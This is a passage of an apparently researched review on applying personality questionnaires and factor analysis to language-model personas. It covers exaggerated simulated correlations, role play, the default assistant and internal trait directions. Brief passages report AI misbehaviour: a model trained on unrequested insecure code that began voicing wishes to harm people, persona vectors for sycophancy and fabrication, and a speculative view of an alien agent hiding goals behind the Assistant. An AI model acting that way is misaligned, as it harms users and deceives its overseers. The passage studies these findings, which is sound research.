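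A one-factor model of each trait fit GPT-4's answers as well as it fit human answers. A model that split each trait into three parts, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion, fit GPT-4's answers worse than human ones. The one-factor result is also ambiguous, because a bias shared by all the items of a scale can produce the same fit.

### Newer models

Few researchers have repeated these analyses on models from 2025 and 2026. In *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, Münker tested six language models with a questionnaire on styles of humour, which measures four constructs in people. He used exploratory graph analysis, which treats items as points in a network and looks for clusters of closely linked items. The analysis did not recover the four constructs from any model's answers, whereas results from subsamples of the human participants agreed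 closely with one another. Most of the older studies lack that check on human subsamples.

The best result for a newer model comes from *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), in which models answered as real survey participants using information about them. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open Google model, reproduced the five Big Five clusters whatever information the prompt contained, even if it was only demographics. The other three models did so less consistently. The simulated loadings never matched the human ones. More than half of the items differed significantly, and the simulated loadings were often stronger.

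Gemma recovered five clusters from demographics alone, whereas GPT-4, given demographic profiles, had produced an unusable covariance matrix. Newer models may be better at this, but the methods also differ, and sorting items into the right clusters is an easier test than reproducing all their covariances. On a second questionnaire in the same study, even the human answers did not form five clean clusters, because items on agreeableness, openness and neuroticism mixed.

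No study seems to have given the original biographies to a leading commercial model of 2026 and then factor-analysed the items. Most recent work uses one row of data per model.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *Personality Without Persons?*. They first assessed the content validity of five Big Five questionnaires, meaning how well the items cover and suit what the test is supposed to measure. Items written for people fell short, but items adapted for language models could pass. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Because the questionnaire suited language models, the merging is unlikely to come from questions that make no sense for a chatbot.

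Tuning systematically shifted the models' scores towards socially desirable traits, compared with their base versions. If tuning moves several traits in the same direction, and moves some models further than others, those traits will correlate across models even if nothing else connects them. This could account for much of the merging.

Contreras found a similar result in 25 models by starting from items about chatbot behaviour. His largest factor, responsiveness, drew on 11 of his 12 original dimensions, and he describes it as a broad "good assistant" factor. No correlation between his factors and the Big Five scores remained significant after correction for 25 tests, but the largest was 0.53, and 25 models are too few to show that the factors and the Big Five are unrelated. His results suggest that models differ in stable ways that a Big Five questionnaire misses. The results also depend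 on the type of question, because direct statements and described scenarios on the same dimensions ranked the models in unrelated orders (r = −0.07).

These studies are good evidence that the Big Five describe differences between models poorly, but they leave open how well the Big Five describe variation within a population built from one model.

### Sorting the failures

The failures in these studies have different causes, and only some of them say anything about traits.

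| Result | Where it occurred | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any variance in most or many items | Sühr and colleagues without personas; one of the models of Peereboom and colleagues | The rows, which had nothing to make them differ except chance and temperature |
| Low alphas | Demographic profiles of Petrov and colleagues | The rows, since demographics say little about personality |
| A factor of reverse-keyed items | Peereboom and colleagues | Response bias |
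| Forward and reverse items not opposed | Sühr and colleagues | Response bias, or negations that the model misread |
| Different traits strongly correlated | Biographies of Petrov and colleagues; 244 models of Zierahn and colleagues | Flattering answers, or characters that the model portrays as good or bad overall |
| Weak loadings for neuroticism only | GPT-4 with the biographies of Petrov and colleagues | Unclear |

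The strongest evidence that the choice of rows (the simulated respondents) matters is Petrov's comparison, in which changing only the personas made most of GPT-4's Cronbach's alphas poor. The model was the same in both runs, so its abilities and limitations alone cannot explain the difference.

GPT-4's answers to the neuroticism items did not group together, although its answers to the items for each of the other four traits did. The biographies may say too little about worry or moodiness to make the characters differ in neuroticism, or tuning may have made GPT-4 less likely to portray anxious people. Either would weaken the loadings even if GPT-4 had a concept of neuroticism.

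Sühr and Peereboom both leave open whether the models lack human-like traits or the questionnaires fail to measure them. Factor analysis can't distinguish between these possibilities, since both would produce the same table of loadings. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) argue on conceptual grounds that the traits are absent. They compare language models with six defining characteristics of personality and conclude that the models fully meet none of them. This argument does not depend on the factor analyses and is not confirmed by them.

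A better test would give one current model two sets of personas, one made of biographies like those above and the other of descriptions that state each character's traits. Both sets would answer the same balanced questionnaire, and the researcher would compare the results with equally large random samples of people. If the human factors appeared only with the stated traits, the biographies were too thin. If they appeared only after the researcher removed each row's response bias, the bias had hidden them. If a trait's items still failed to covary among characters whose descriptions differed sharply in that trait, the model would be unable to portray the trait consistently. That would be the clearest evidence so far that the human factors are absent, although it would apply to the model's skill at playing characters and not to a personality of its own.

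## Why simulated respondents can reproduce or exaggerate human correlations

In some persona populations, the correlations among questionnaire scores resemble the human ones but are usually too strong. There are at least five possible reasons, which can operate together and differ in how much the model must have learned about people.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Simulated answers contain less random error than human ones | The excess disappears once the human correlations are corrected for measurement error |
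| Personas leave out most of the differences between people | Some excess survives that correction, but the simulated correlations shrink sharply when the persona's attributes are held constant |
| Similarly worded items get similar answers | Correlations follow the similarity of the texts, even for newly written items |
| The model has learned which traits people expect to go together | Correlations remain after a control for wording, and familiar associations are the most exaggerated |
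| The model saw the questionnaire or its results in training | Published questionnaires match better than new ones |

### Big Five answers as personas

In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu and colleagues had each model read a participant's 20 Big Five answers and then fill in nine other questionnaires as that person. All 816 participants had answered the same questionnaires, so the researchers could calculate the correlation between any two scales in both the human and the simulated data.

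They then regressed the simulated correlations on the human ones. For Gemini 2.5, the human correlations accounted for 92% of the variation in the simulated ones, and the slope was 1.42. If the line passes close to zero, two scales that correlate at 0.30 in people correlate at about 0.43 in the simulation. Every model they tested had a slope above 1. Gemini's slope stayed at 1.41 or 1.42 when they shuffled the Big Five items or asked each question in a separate call, so carry-over between answers can't be the cause of the exaggeration.

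Liu and colleagues attribute the exaggerated correlations to noise in people's answers. Human attention and response styles fluctuate, which weakens correlations, whereas a model applies one consistent style to every person it simulates. As evidence, they report that Big Five correlations were 1.08 times as strong among the 309 participants who passed attention checks as in the full sample. That ratio is consistent with their explanation but far below 1.42, although attentive people also make random errors.

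### Correcting for measurement error

The noise account can be tested more directly, because there is a standard correction for random error:

r(corrected) = r(observed) / √(α₁α₂)

α₁ and α₂ are the reliabilities of the two scales. If both are 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.35 becomes 0.50 after correction. A model that reproduced the error-free correlations would then have a slope of 1/0.7 = 1.43 against the observed human correlations and 1.0 against the corrected ones.

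Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) made this comparison in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, using 272 Taiwanese students who had answered seven questionnaires containing 16 subscales. They tested 14 variants of the open Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, half base and half tuned, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each questionnaire in turn served as the persona, and the model answered the items of the other six one at a time. The uncorrected slope rose from 0.52 in the smallest tuned Qwen model to 1.53 in the largest.

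After correction, the slopes of the models with at least 7 billion parameters were still between 1.19 and 1.39. Hsu and colleagues say the published version of Liu's study reports corrected slopes near 1.0, and they suggest the difference may arise because Liu used only the Big Five as input.

However, the result depends on which scales go into the calculation, as an appendix to their paper makes clear.

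| Scales included | Number of pairs | Corrected slopes, 7 billion parameters and above | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 subscales | 116 to 120 | 0.62 to 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 12 subscales with alpha of at least 0.60 | 62 to 66 | 0.78 to 1.05 | 0.92 |
| 9 subscales with alpha of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.80 to 1.05 | 0.94 |
| 5 subscales with alpha of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.22 to 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Seven whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.19 to 1.39 | 1.26 |

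Hsu and colleagues attribute the low values to Big Five subscales of two items each. Alpha is unreliable for two items and probably too low here, so the correction raises the human correlations too much. This is a fair objection to the first row of the table, but four of these short subscales had alphas between 0.30 and 0.60, and the mean slope stayed below 1 even after cutoffs of 0.60 and 0.70 removed the least reliable subscales. The slopes clearly exceed 1 only for ten pairs of subscales, or for whole questionnaires, some of which combine different things, such as positive and negative feelings. So it is unclear whether the exaggeration remains after the correction.

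The regression line also had a positive intercept, with a median of 0.10 across the 14 variants, so scales that are unrelated in people tend to have a small positive correlation in the simulation. With a slope of 1.4 and an intercept of 0.10, a human correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.52, while one of −0.30 becomes −0.32. Hsu and colleagues mention acquiescence as one possible cause but did not test it.

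### The differences that personas leave out

Two people with identical Big Five answers can still differ in stress, perhaps because one has just lost a job. That difference isn't measurement error, because both would give much the same answers next week. A persona built only from Big Five answers contains nothing about the job, so the simulated population lacks that difference.

Suppose that stress and loneliness each correlate at 0.6 with a tendency to worry and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation in people is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Now suppose the model gives each simulated respondent the typical stress and loneliness for their level of worry, plus random variation that makes up 20% of the variance in each score. Simulated stress then correlates at √0.8 = 0.89 with worry and at 0.80 with loneliness. If all three scales have a reliability of 0.9, correcting for measurement error raises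 the human correlations only to 0.67 and 0.40.

Any method that predicts a typical score from partial information also exaggerates correlations. Liu and colleagues added random noise to a linear regression's predictions. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.25 to 1, the slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12. They present this as support for noise filtering, but it also means that a regression with very little noise exaggerates human correlations about as much as the language models do. A model can therefore exaggerate these correlations without reasoning about psychology.

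This also weakens another of their arguments. Across models, the slope was almost perfectly related to how well the simulated scores predicted participants' real scores (R² = 0.95), which they take as a sign that the exaggeration is not an incidental artifact. But random variation in a model's answers lowers their correlations with the persona and with the real scores by the same factor, so models that add less of it will do better on both measures.

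In the study described earlier, Suchecki and Florès found the same pattern in attitudes. The listed attributes predicted the models' attitudes far better than they predicted people's.

The most direct evidence concerns political and social attitudes. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, on 52 attitude questions. The personas consisted of demographic traits. They measured constraint, which is how tightly a population's beliefs hang together, in two ways:

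- the share of variance explained by the first principal component;
- a measure based on the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when no items correlate and approaches 0 as the items become predictable from one another. For two items it is 1 − r².

Constraint was substantially higher among the personas than among people. When Barrie and Cerina controlled for the persona traits, it fell far more for the models than for people, as one would expect if the simulated attitudes are correlated mainly through the listed demographics, while people's attitudes are also linked by things a demographic profile leaves out. The models also overemphasised the leading dimension of American opinion and lacked some of the smaller ones, so dividing the simulated correlations by a constant would not reproduce the human structure.

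### Similar wording

Many items on a scale are near-paraphrases, so anything that responds to the meaning of the text, including a person, will answer them alike. In 2014, Arnulf and colleagues used language algorithms to measure how similar the items in workplace surveys were and predicted much of the pattern in people's answers from the text alone, although this worked poorly for a personality test. More recent work uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* cites Wulff and Mata, who use them to find questionnaires that may be redundant because their texts are so similar.

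Liu and colleagues tested whether wording alone could explain how well a language model matches the human correlations. Their program predicted each person's scores from their Big Five answers, weighting each answer by its text similarity to the target item. The human correlations explained 52% of the variation in the program's correlations, against 92% for Gemini, and the slope was 0.99. The researchers treat this as a failure, but 52% is a lot for a method that relates items only by text similarity, though they had to reverse the predictions for reverse-scored items by hand.

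Hsu and colleagues instead controlled for item similarity statistically. They calculated how similar the items of each pair of subscales were, using either the model's own word representations or a separate text encoder, and removed this similarity from the comparison between simulated and human correlations. The match fell by an average of only 0.002 with the model's own representations and 0.008 with the encoder, and never by more than 0.036.

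Both tests suggest that wording doesn't explain the correlations between different questionnaires. They provide less evidence about items within one scale, where wording overlaps most and which supply most of the evidence for factor analysis. Similarity measures also often place opposite statements close together, because "I worry a lot" and "I never worry" share most of their words. A control based on such a measure may therefore remove too little of the effect of wording.

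A finding from *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* suggests that wording matters within a questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini answered 25 items about computer skills as 331 British people, each described only by age and gender. A six-factor model fitted the simulated answers with a CFI of 0.945, but age and gender can't produce six factors if their effects are linear. Much of the structure probably came from the prompt, which contained all 25 items at once, so the model could answer related items alike.

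### Learned associations between traits

A model could also have learned from text that anxious people tend to be lonely, and could apply this to every persona. Such associations may be accurate or may be stereotypes.

The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. In Liu's study, models typically turned the 20 answers into a short character sketch, such as a sensitive and rather pessimistic person, and then answered as that character. When the researchers gave them only the sketch, the slope fell only slightly, from 1.41 to 1.33 for Gemini and from 1.62 to 1.54 for Claude. Other models marked which Big Five items each piece of reasoning used. Added up by trait, these choices correlated at 0.98 with the weights of a regression trained on the human data, but item by item the correlation was only 0.62. The models seem to pick out the trait that matters and treat the items within it as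 interchangeable. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but the sketch experiment doesn't depend on whether it does.

Hsu and colleagues looked for the associations inside the models. For each subscale, they wrote prompts in which a person gave either the highest or the lowest possible answers to its items and random answers to the rest. They recorded the model's internal activations as it answered everyday questions in that role, and subtracted the average for the low prompts from the average for the high ones. This gave a direction in the model's internal space for each subscale, such as loneliness. They then compared the similarities among the 16 directions with the human correlations among the 16 subscales.

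| Model | Slope of simulated on human correlations | Match between internal directions and human correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion, tuned | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, 7 billion, tuned | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| Llama, 8 billion, base | 1.00 | −0.06 |
| Llama, 8 billion, tuned | 1.35 | 0.37 |
| Qwen, 14 billion, base | 1.28 | 0.13 |
| Qwen, 14 billion, tuned | 1.53 | 0.66 |

The other answers in these prompts were random, so the researchers did not build in any correlation between loneliness and, for example, life satisfaction. The larger tuned models' match with human correlations must therefore come from the models. Controlling for item similarity barely changed this match.

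Models with a better internal match tended to exaggerate human correlations more (r = 0.68 across the 14 variants). But Hsu and colleagues state that their results do not show that the directions produce the questionnaire answers. The untuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model exaggerated human correlations with almost no internal match, so exaggeration doesn't require these directions. The researchers also added directions to the activations and measured how the answers changed. In one run on the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pattern of changes somewhat resembled the human correlations (r = 0.28, p = 0.009). In another run, which used directions found by the method above, the resemblance was not statistically significant (r = 0.14, p = 0.216).

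The associations that models learn between groups and answers can be fairly accurate rather than too strong. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, 37 models answered a workplace survey as Lithuanian employees. Switching only a persona's role between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the difference of 0.46 between real managers and other employees. Switching only the gender moved them by 0.06, and the human data showed no significant gender difference.

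In other cases the correlations do look exaggerated. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which believing misinformation and wanting to share it were more strongly correlated among simulated respondents than among people. The simulated respondents also gave too much weight to attitudes and too little to the characteristics of people's social networks, which matter most in the human data. This may be because texts about why people share false stories are more likely to mention their beliefs than the size of their networks.

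### Questionnaires in the training data

Well-known questionnaires, their scoring keys and articles reporting which scales correlate are widely available online. If models relied on this material, they should reproduce human correlations best on published instruments.

The evidence so far suggests that memorised items are not the main cause. The models in *Plausible but Not Valid* could reproduce at most 4.7% of the survey's items word for word, and recall was unrelated to how closely a model's answers resembled the human data. That test doesn't cover knowledge of published findings, which a model can have without remembering any items.

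*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* goes further, because two of its four questionnaires were new. One measured shame and guilt about using AI, the other anxiety about AI. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini's answers to choose the items and find the factors, and only then recruited 301 British people for each scale. The factors found in simulation fitted the human answers with CFIs of 0.963 and 0.943. The model's training data ended in October 2023 and the people answered in early 2025, so the training data can't have included their answers.

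The two existing scales did worse than the new ones. The computer-skills scale kept its factors, but its loadings differed somewhat between the model and people, and a scale on noticing climate change fit the simulated answers poorly (CFI 0.83). Memorisation predicts the opposite, though four questionnaires and one model are thin evidence. The result fits the wording explanation better, since the researchers chose the new scales' items for how cleanly the model's answers to them grouped.

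### How useful the match is

Researchers who want to replace or pilot a human sample need to know whether simulated answers support the same conclusions as human ones. *Plausible but Not Valid* compared the models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical generator that uses no language model and copies how often people choose each answer and how the items correlate. The copula was fitted to the answers of 163 of the employees and used to simulate the other 100. It scored 0.82 on an index that combines answer distributions, correlations, reliability, an indirect effect and group differences, compared with 0.81 for the best language model and 0.89 for the real answers of those 100 people.

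This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had seen only a profile of each person's job and background, and no human answers to the survey. Matching a generator fitted to 163 people is therefore a respectable result, but a researcher who already has data from those people gains nothing from the model.

The excess correlation also has practical costs:

- Subscales merge. By a common test of whether two subscales measure different things, 67% of the models' pairs failed, compared with 33% in people.
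- Effects grow. In people, attitudes to change affected performance through work engagement with a strength of 0.16. In five models the same effect was between 0.69 and 1.19.
- Predictions fail. A regression trained on simulated answers did worse on new people than simply guessing the average (R² of −0.14), while one trained on human answers reached 0.28.

Simulated answers may still save time in a pilot study of which items group together, as the work on new AI scales suggests. Using them to decide how many people to recruit could leave a study with far too few participants, because they can make an effect look several times stronger than it is. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* therefore recommends counting a structure cleaner than the one in human data as a failure.

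### Knowing the correlations

Suppose a psychologist receives the Big Five answers of 816 strangers and uses them to fill in stress and loneliness questionnaires for each person. If she is skilled, the scores will correlate much as the strangers' own scores would, and probably more strongly, because she gives similar people similar answers. A factor analysis of her forms would describe her beliefs about personality, not her own stress level.

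A close match between simulated and human correlations is evidence of the same kind of knowledge, and a model can produce one without predicting individuals' scores well. In Liu's study, when the models saw only the Big Five answers, their scores correlated with the participants' own scores at only 0.37 to 0.44 on average. In the computer-skills study, the simulated general-ability score correlated at 0.27 with the person's real general-ability score and at 0.35 with their real problem-solving score, so the simulation captured little about which skills a particular person had.

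The internal directions that Hsu and colleagues found don't change this. They suggest that the larger tuned models store the associations in an organised form, as the psychologist presumably does. A researcher could claim that a model itself has the human structure only if its own answers, given without an assigned character, varied along the same dimensions. When Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, the models' answers hardly varied.

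## Whether persona variation measures the model or the characters

Suppose a psychologist gives an actor 100 character descriptions and a personality questionnaire, and the actor fills in the questionnaire once as each character. Factor analysis of the 100 sheets finds five clean factors. Nobody would conclude that these factors describe how the actor's own personality varies. The same objection applies to persona populations, and it has three premises:

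- A persona tells the model whom to portray.
- The answers therefore describe the portrayed character.
- The rows differ only in their personas, so the variation across rows is variation among characters.

If all three hold, the factors describe a cast of characters and reveal nothing about the model. But each premise is only partly true.

Models don't always fully adopt the persona they are assigned. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles and found that some responses were only partly in character. For roles close to an assistant's work, such as lawyer or debugger, the models typically took on the job but still described themselves as AI. Rows like these show how the assistant answers when given a job title.

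The answers also don't describe one definite character, because a description of a few sentences leaves most traits open. The last premise leaves out the actor's role in connecting the traits. If all her generous characters turn out to be untidy, although no description mentions tidiness, the link comes from her, and another actor given the same descriptions might not make it. So the objection refutes the claim that persona factors are dimensions of the model's own personality, but the factors may still describe how this model portrays people.

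### Role play without a prepared part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) goes further than the objection and treats everything a chatbot writes as role play. A hidden text at the start of the conversation describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues as such a character probably would. The paper concludes that a model has no authentic voice and that "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, a sheet without a persona also describes a character, and a persona study can't miss the model's real personality because the model doesn't have one.

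They also think the comparison with an actor is imperfect. An actor studies a part in advance, whereas a model keeps a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, and each new sentence narrows it. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the model is the player who thinks of an object. If the user gives up, sees the answer and regenerates it, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one both times.

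Factor analysis results can depend on whether items share a context. Suppose a description doesn't mention anxiety, and the model is equally likely to portray a calm character, who answers 2 to every item about worrying, or an anxious one, who answers 4. If each item gets a fresh context, the model draws a character again each time, so two worry items have zero correlation. If the same items share a context, the later answers stay consistent with the first, so the items correlate almost perfectly. In fresh contexts, covariance can come only from what the descriptions determine.

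Shanahan and colleagues limited their paper to base models. The assistants that most researchers study have had much further training, which may have given one character a special position.

### The default assistant character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three Anthropic researchers, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mostly deal with the Assistant, so its traits largely determine how the product behaves. A persona study samples the model's other characters and may leave out the Assistant.

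Their account also gives a reason to study the other personas. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code that users had not requested, its responses began to include wishes to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like that sort of character. The effect disappeared when the training prompts requested insecure code. If this explanation is right, the associations between traits that the model has learned affect how the Assistant changes in training. Factors found across personas could then help predict those changes, even though none of the personas is the Assistant.

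They are unsure how complete this picture is and describe several views of what else might be going on behind the characters. The last column of the table applies each view to persona studies.

| View | What lies behind the characters | What a persona study could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A simulator with no goals of its own | The Assistant's traits, if it is not among the rows |
| Router | A simple mechanism that selects which character appears | The selection, because the researcher assigns the character |
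| Unfaithful actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant and sometimes distorts the part | The hidden character's goals |
| Shoggoth (named after a fictional monster) | An alien agent that uses the Assistant as a mask | Goals that might never affect a questionnaire |

One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences can spread beyond its own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, which the model likes, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, although it was completing the user's message, not speaking as the Assistant. Across 50 versions that varied the tasks and which side of the coin led to each, it favoured the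 outcome that led to the preferred task. The base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

If trained preferences can affect a user's coin toss, they might also affect a character's answers. Marks and colleagues caution that such observations don't settle which view is right.

### What the model adds to every character

On a third view, the way persona descriptions map to answers is a property of the model, and persona studies measure it. The studies by De Duro and by Suchecki and Florès support this, since the same attributes affected answers to different degrees in different models and in people.

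The model may also add some of its own default character. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared three settings in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model: answering emotional messages as the default assistant, answering them as one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and writing stories about characters. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that often match recognisable concepts.

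Across three layers of the network, the assistant shared 98 features with the personas and 12 with the story characters. At the two deeper layers, features that made text more assistant-like were about a third to three-fifths as active in the personas as in the default assistant, and absent from the stories. These proportions are rough because only seven such features remained at those layers, but the researchers confirmed their main findings on a Llama model.

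A mixture of this kind can create a factor. Let a row's answer to item i be

xᵢ = (1 − w)cᵢ + w aᵢ

where cᵢ is the answer that the description alone would produce, aᵢ is the default assistant's answer, and w is the assistant's influence on that row, between 0 and 1. If w is unrelated to the descriptions, the covariance of two items is

Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[(1 − w)²] Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ) + Var(w) dᵢdⱼ

where dᵢ is the difference between the assistant's answer and the average character's. If w is the same in every row, the second term is zero and the assistant's influence only shifts the averages. But suppose w has a standard deviation of 0.2 across rows, and the assistant answers each keyed item 1.5 points more favourably than the average character. The second term is then 0.04 × 2.25 = 0.09, which gives a correlation of 0.15 between items with a variance of 0.6. Forty such items would have a first eigenvalue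 of about 6.9 even if the descriptions produced no covariance at all. The factor would look like good character but would really measure how far the assistant shows through each part.

Danilov's results suggest a check in which the model answers the questionnaire as each character and also writes a story where the same character fills it in. If the assistant influences story characters less, a factor caused by that influence should be smaller in the story answers.

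### Model, instance and persona

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "model", which can refer to different things. Hung, Long, Sebo and colleagues argue in *Studying AI Welfare Empirically* (2026) that a test may fail to distinguish between the model, the instance and the persona. The model is the trained network, an instance is one running conversation with it, and a persona is the character in that conversation. The answer to an item such as "I remember people's birthdays" depends on which of these it describes. The model may know thousands of famous birthdays, an instance forgets everything when its conversation ends, and the persona may be an aunt who remembers her family's birthdays.

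Research designs differ in which of the three changes from row to row. The last column gives the number of conversations used to produce one row of data from a 60-item questionnaire.

| Design | Model | Persona | Instances per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, shared context | Same | None assigned | 1 |
| Repeated sampling, fresh contexts | Same | None assigned | 60 |
| Personas, shared context | Same | Different | 1 |
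| Personas, fresh contexts | Same | Different | 60 |
| Training seeds, fresh contexts | Different | None assigned | 60 |

With fresh contexts, a persona row combines 60 instances that share only the model and the description. In a shared context, each row is one instance playing one persona.

Behaviour can be just as ambiguous as questionnaire answers. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) discusses the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which some AI agents sacrificed their own scores to test techniques for other agents. These agents may have acted out of concern for the others or treated the whole group as themselves.

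It is unclear how much this ambiguity affects scores. Hung planned to vary which entity the questions were about but ran only one version.

The ambiguity is also a reason to write new tests for AI, as Sühr and co-authors argued in *Position* (2025). A questionnaire for people never has to specify which entity is answering. But new items alone don't remove the role-play objection. If a researcher asks a model playing a pirate whether it adds unrequested disclaimers, the answer still describes the pirate.

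### Directions inside the model

Another reply to the objection is that traits correspond to directions in the model's internal activity, and these belong to the network whichever character is speaking. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* uses that name for patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Researchers find such a vector much as Hsu and colleagues found their directions, by comparing the model's activity when it shows a trait strongly and when it shows it weakly. According to a summary by Marks and colleagues, the paper behind the idea, by Chen and colleagues (2025), found vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector to the model's activity produced the corresponding behaviour. System prompts, examples in the prompt and training data all moved the model along the same vectors.

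The training result is the most relevant because it connects playing a sycophantic character with becoming a more sycophantic assistant. It doesn't show that questionnaire factors match the vectors, or that the assistant varies along them when nobody assigns a persona.

Lu and colleagues came closer to a factor analysis of the characters. For each of their 275 roles, they collected 1,200 responses and averaged the model's internal activity over those that were sufficiently in character. A role could have one average for full role play and another for partial, which gave 377 to 463 averages per model. They then ran a principal component analysis on each model's averages, and between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance, depending on the model. The first component ran from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as evaluator and consultant.

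The default assistant was only 3% of the range from one end of this first component. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 27% of the range from either end. An average over many personas would therefore misrepresent the default assistant's position on the main dimension. A separate analysis of 240 traits gave a similar first component, with conscientious and calm at one end and flippant and bitter at the other.

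The assistant also moved along this dimension when it had no assigned persona. Requests for coding help and instructions kept it near its usual position, while emotional conversations and questions about its own nature pushed it away. Restricting this movement reduced harmful or bizarre responses without reducing the models' abilities. This is the best evidence that the model itself varies along at least one of the dimensions that distinguish personas. But this dimension measures how assistant-like the model is, and extraversion or any other questionnaire trait may not behave the same way.

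Studies of the Big Five are less conclusive. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* derived a direction for each trait from the characters' questionnaire scores and found little overlap between traits. But the directions along which the model's activity varied most were almost perpendicular to the trait directions, so they may capture only a small part of how the characters differ. The paper leaves open whether the model stores separate factors or one shared structure. *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives* (2026) trained versions of a model on different levels of each trait and plotted the changes in their weights on two principal components. The traits separated clearly, but a two-dimensional plot can't show how many factors there are.

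Shared internal directions therefore show that persona studies can reveal something about the network, which resolves only part of the objection. To show that a questionnaire factor describes the default assistant, researchers would also need evidence that the assistant varies along that factor without a persona.

### Tests that separate the readings

One test keeps the personas the same and changes the model. The covariances depend on both the persona descriptions and how the model maps them to answers, so any difference between models must come from the mapping or from random variation in the answers. In Hsu's comparison, which was a test of this kind, the same students' answers produced much stronger correlations in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

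In Lu's study, the roles were arranged almost identically along the first component of all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The second component was similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89) but less so in Gemma (below 0.61), and Gemma's third component was nearly unrelated to the others. Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement, because all three models were given the same list of roles and were probably trained on similar text.

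A stronger design crosses two sets of personas with two models. If the loadings change with the personas but not with the model, the factors come mainly from the personas. If the opposite happens, they come mainly from the model.

Researchers can also compare models that share a base model but had different post-training. Hung included one such pair, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 3, whose preferences correlated at only 0.05. That fits the view that post-training creates the default character, but Hermes gave usable answers to only 37% of the questions, so noise could explain the low correlation. Lu found nearly identical components in the base and tuned versions of Gemma, which suggests that post-training hardly changes the range of characters. But the base version had processed responses written by the tuned one, so the similarity may come partly from those responses.

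The next test compares persona rows with rows that have no persona. The obvious version fails because Sühr's models hardly varied without a persona. One alternative is to check whether the default assistant fits the persona factors. Suppose characters who rate "organised" 5 usually rate "punctual" about 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the assistant rates them 5 and 2, its "punctual" rating is more than four standard deviations below the expected one, and the factor doesn't extend to the assistant.

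*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related method. It prompts the model to be high, low or neutral on a trait and estimates the trait score from where the model's internal activity under the neutral prompt lies between its activity under the other two. This assumes that the default model lies on the line between the two portrayals.

Another option is to make the rows without a persona vary naturally, for example by starting each with a different real conversation before the questionnaire. Lu's results on emotional conversations suggest that this would shift the assistant. If the factors across conversations matched those across personas, the role-play objection would be much weaker for those factors.

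Finally, researchers can check whether questionnaire factors predict behaviour in tasks. Contreras found a near-zero correlation between self-reports and behaviour, but this came from comparing different models, not personas within one model. For preferences, the abstract in *New experimental paper on LLM welfare*, a forum post about work by Tagliabue and Dung, reports reliable correlations between models' stated preferences and their choices in a virtual environment or of conversation topics. The agreement was stronger in some models and conditions than in others, and it is weak evidence about personality factors.

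The task can also assign a role. In Cassel's experiments, Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a distressed subagent in 43% of cases when they were its manager, but supported a struggling peer in 14%. The two situations differed in other ways, so the role is only one possible explanation. Behavioural tests should therefore cover several roles, or the researcher may mistake a reaction to the role for a trait.

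If the questionnaire predicts behaviour while the persona is still in the prompt, the model is portraying the character consistently, which is compatible with the role-play objection. A more informative test would be to train 20 or more copies of a model on different narrow tasks and measure how each copy's behaviour changes with no persona in the prompt. If behaviours that load on the same persona factor also change together across the copies, the factor describes something about the model that remains when it isn't playing a character.

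## Ability tests taken by simulated examinees

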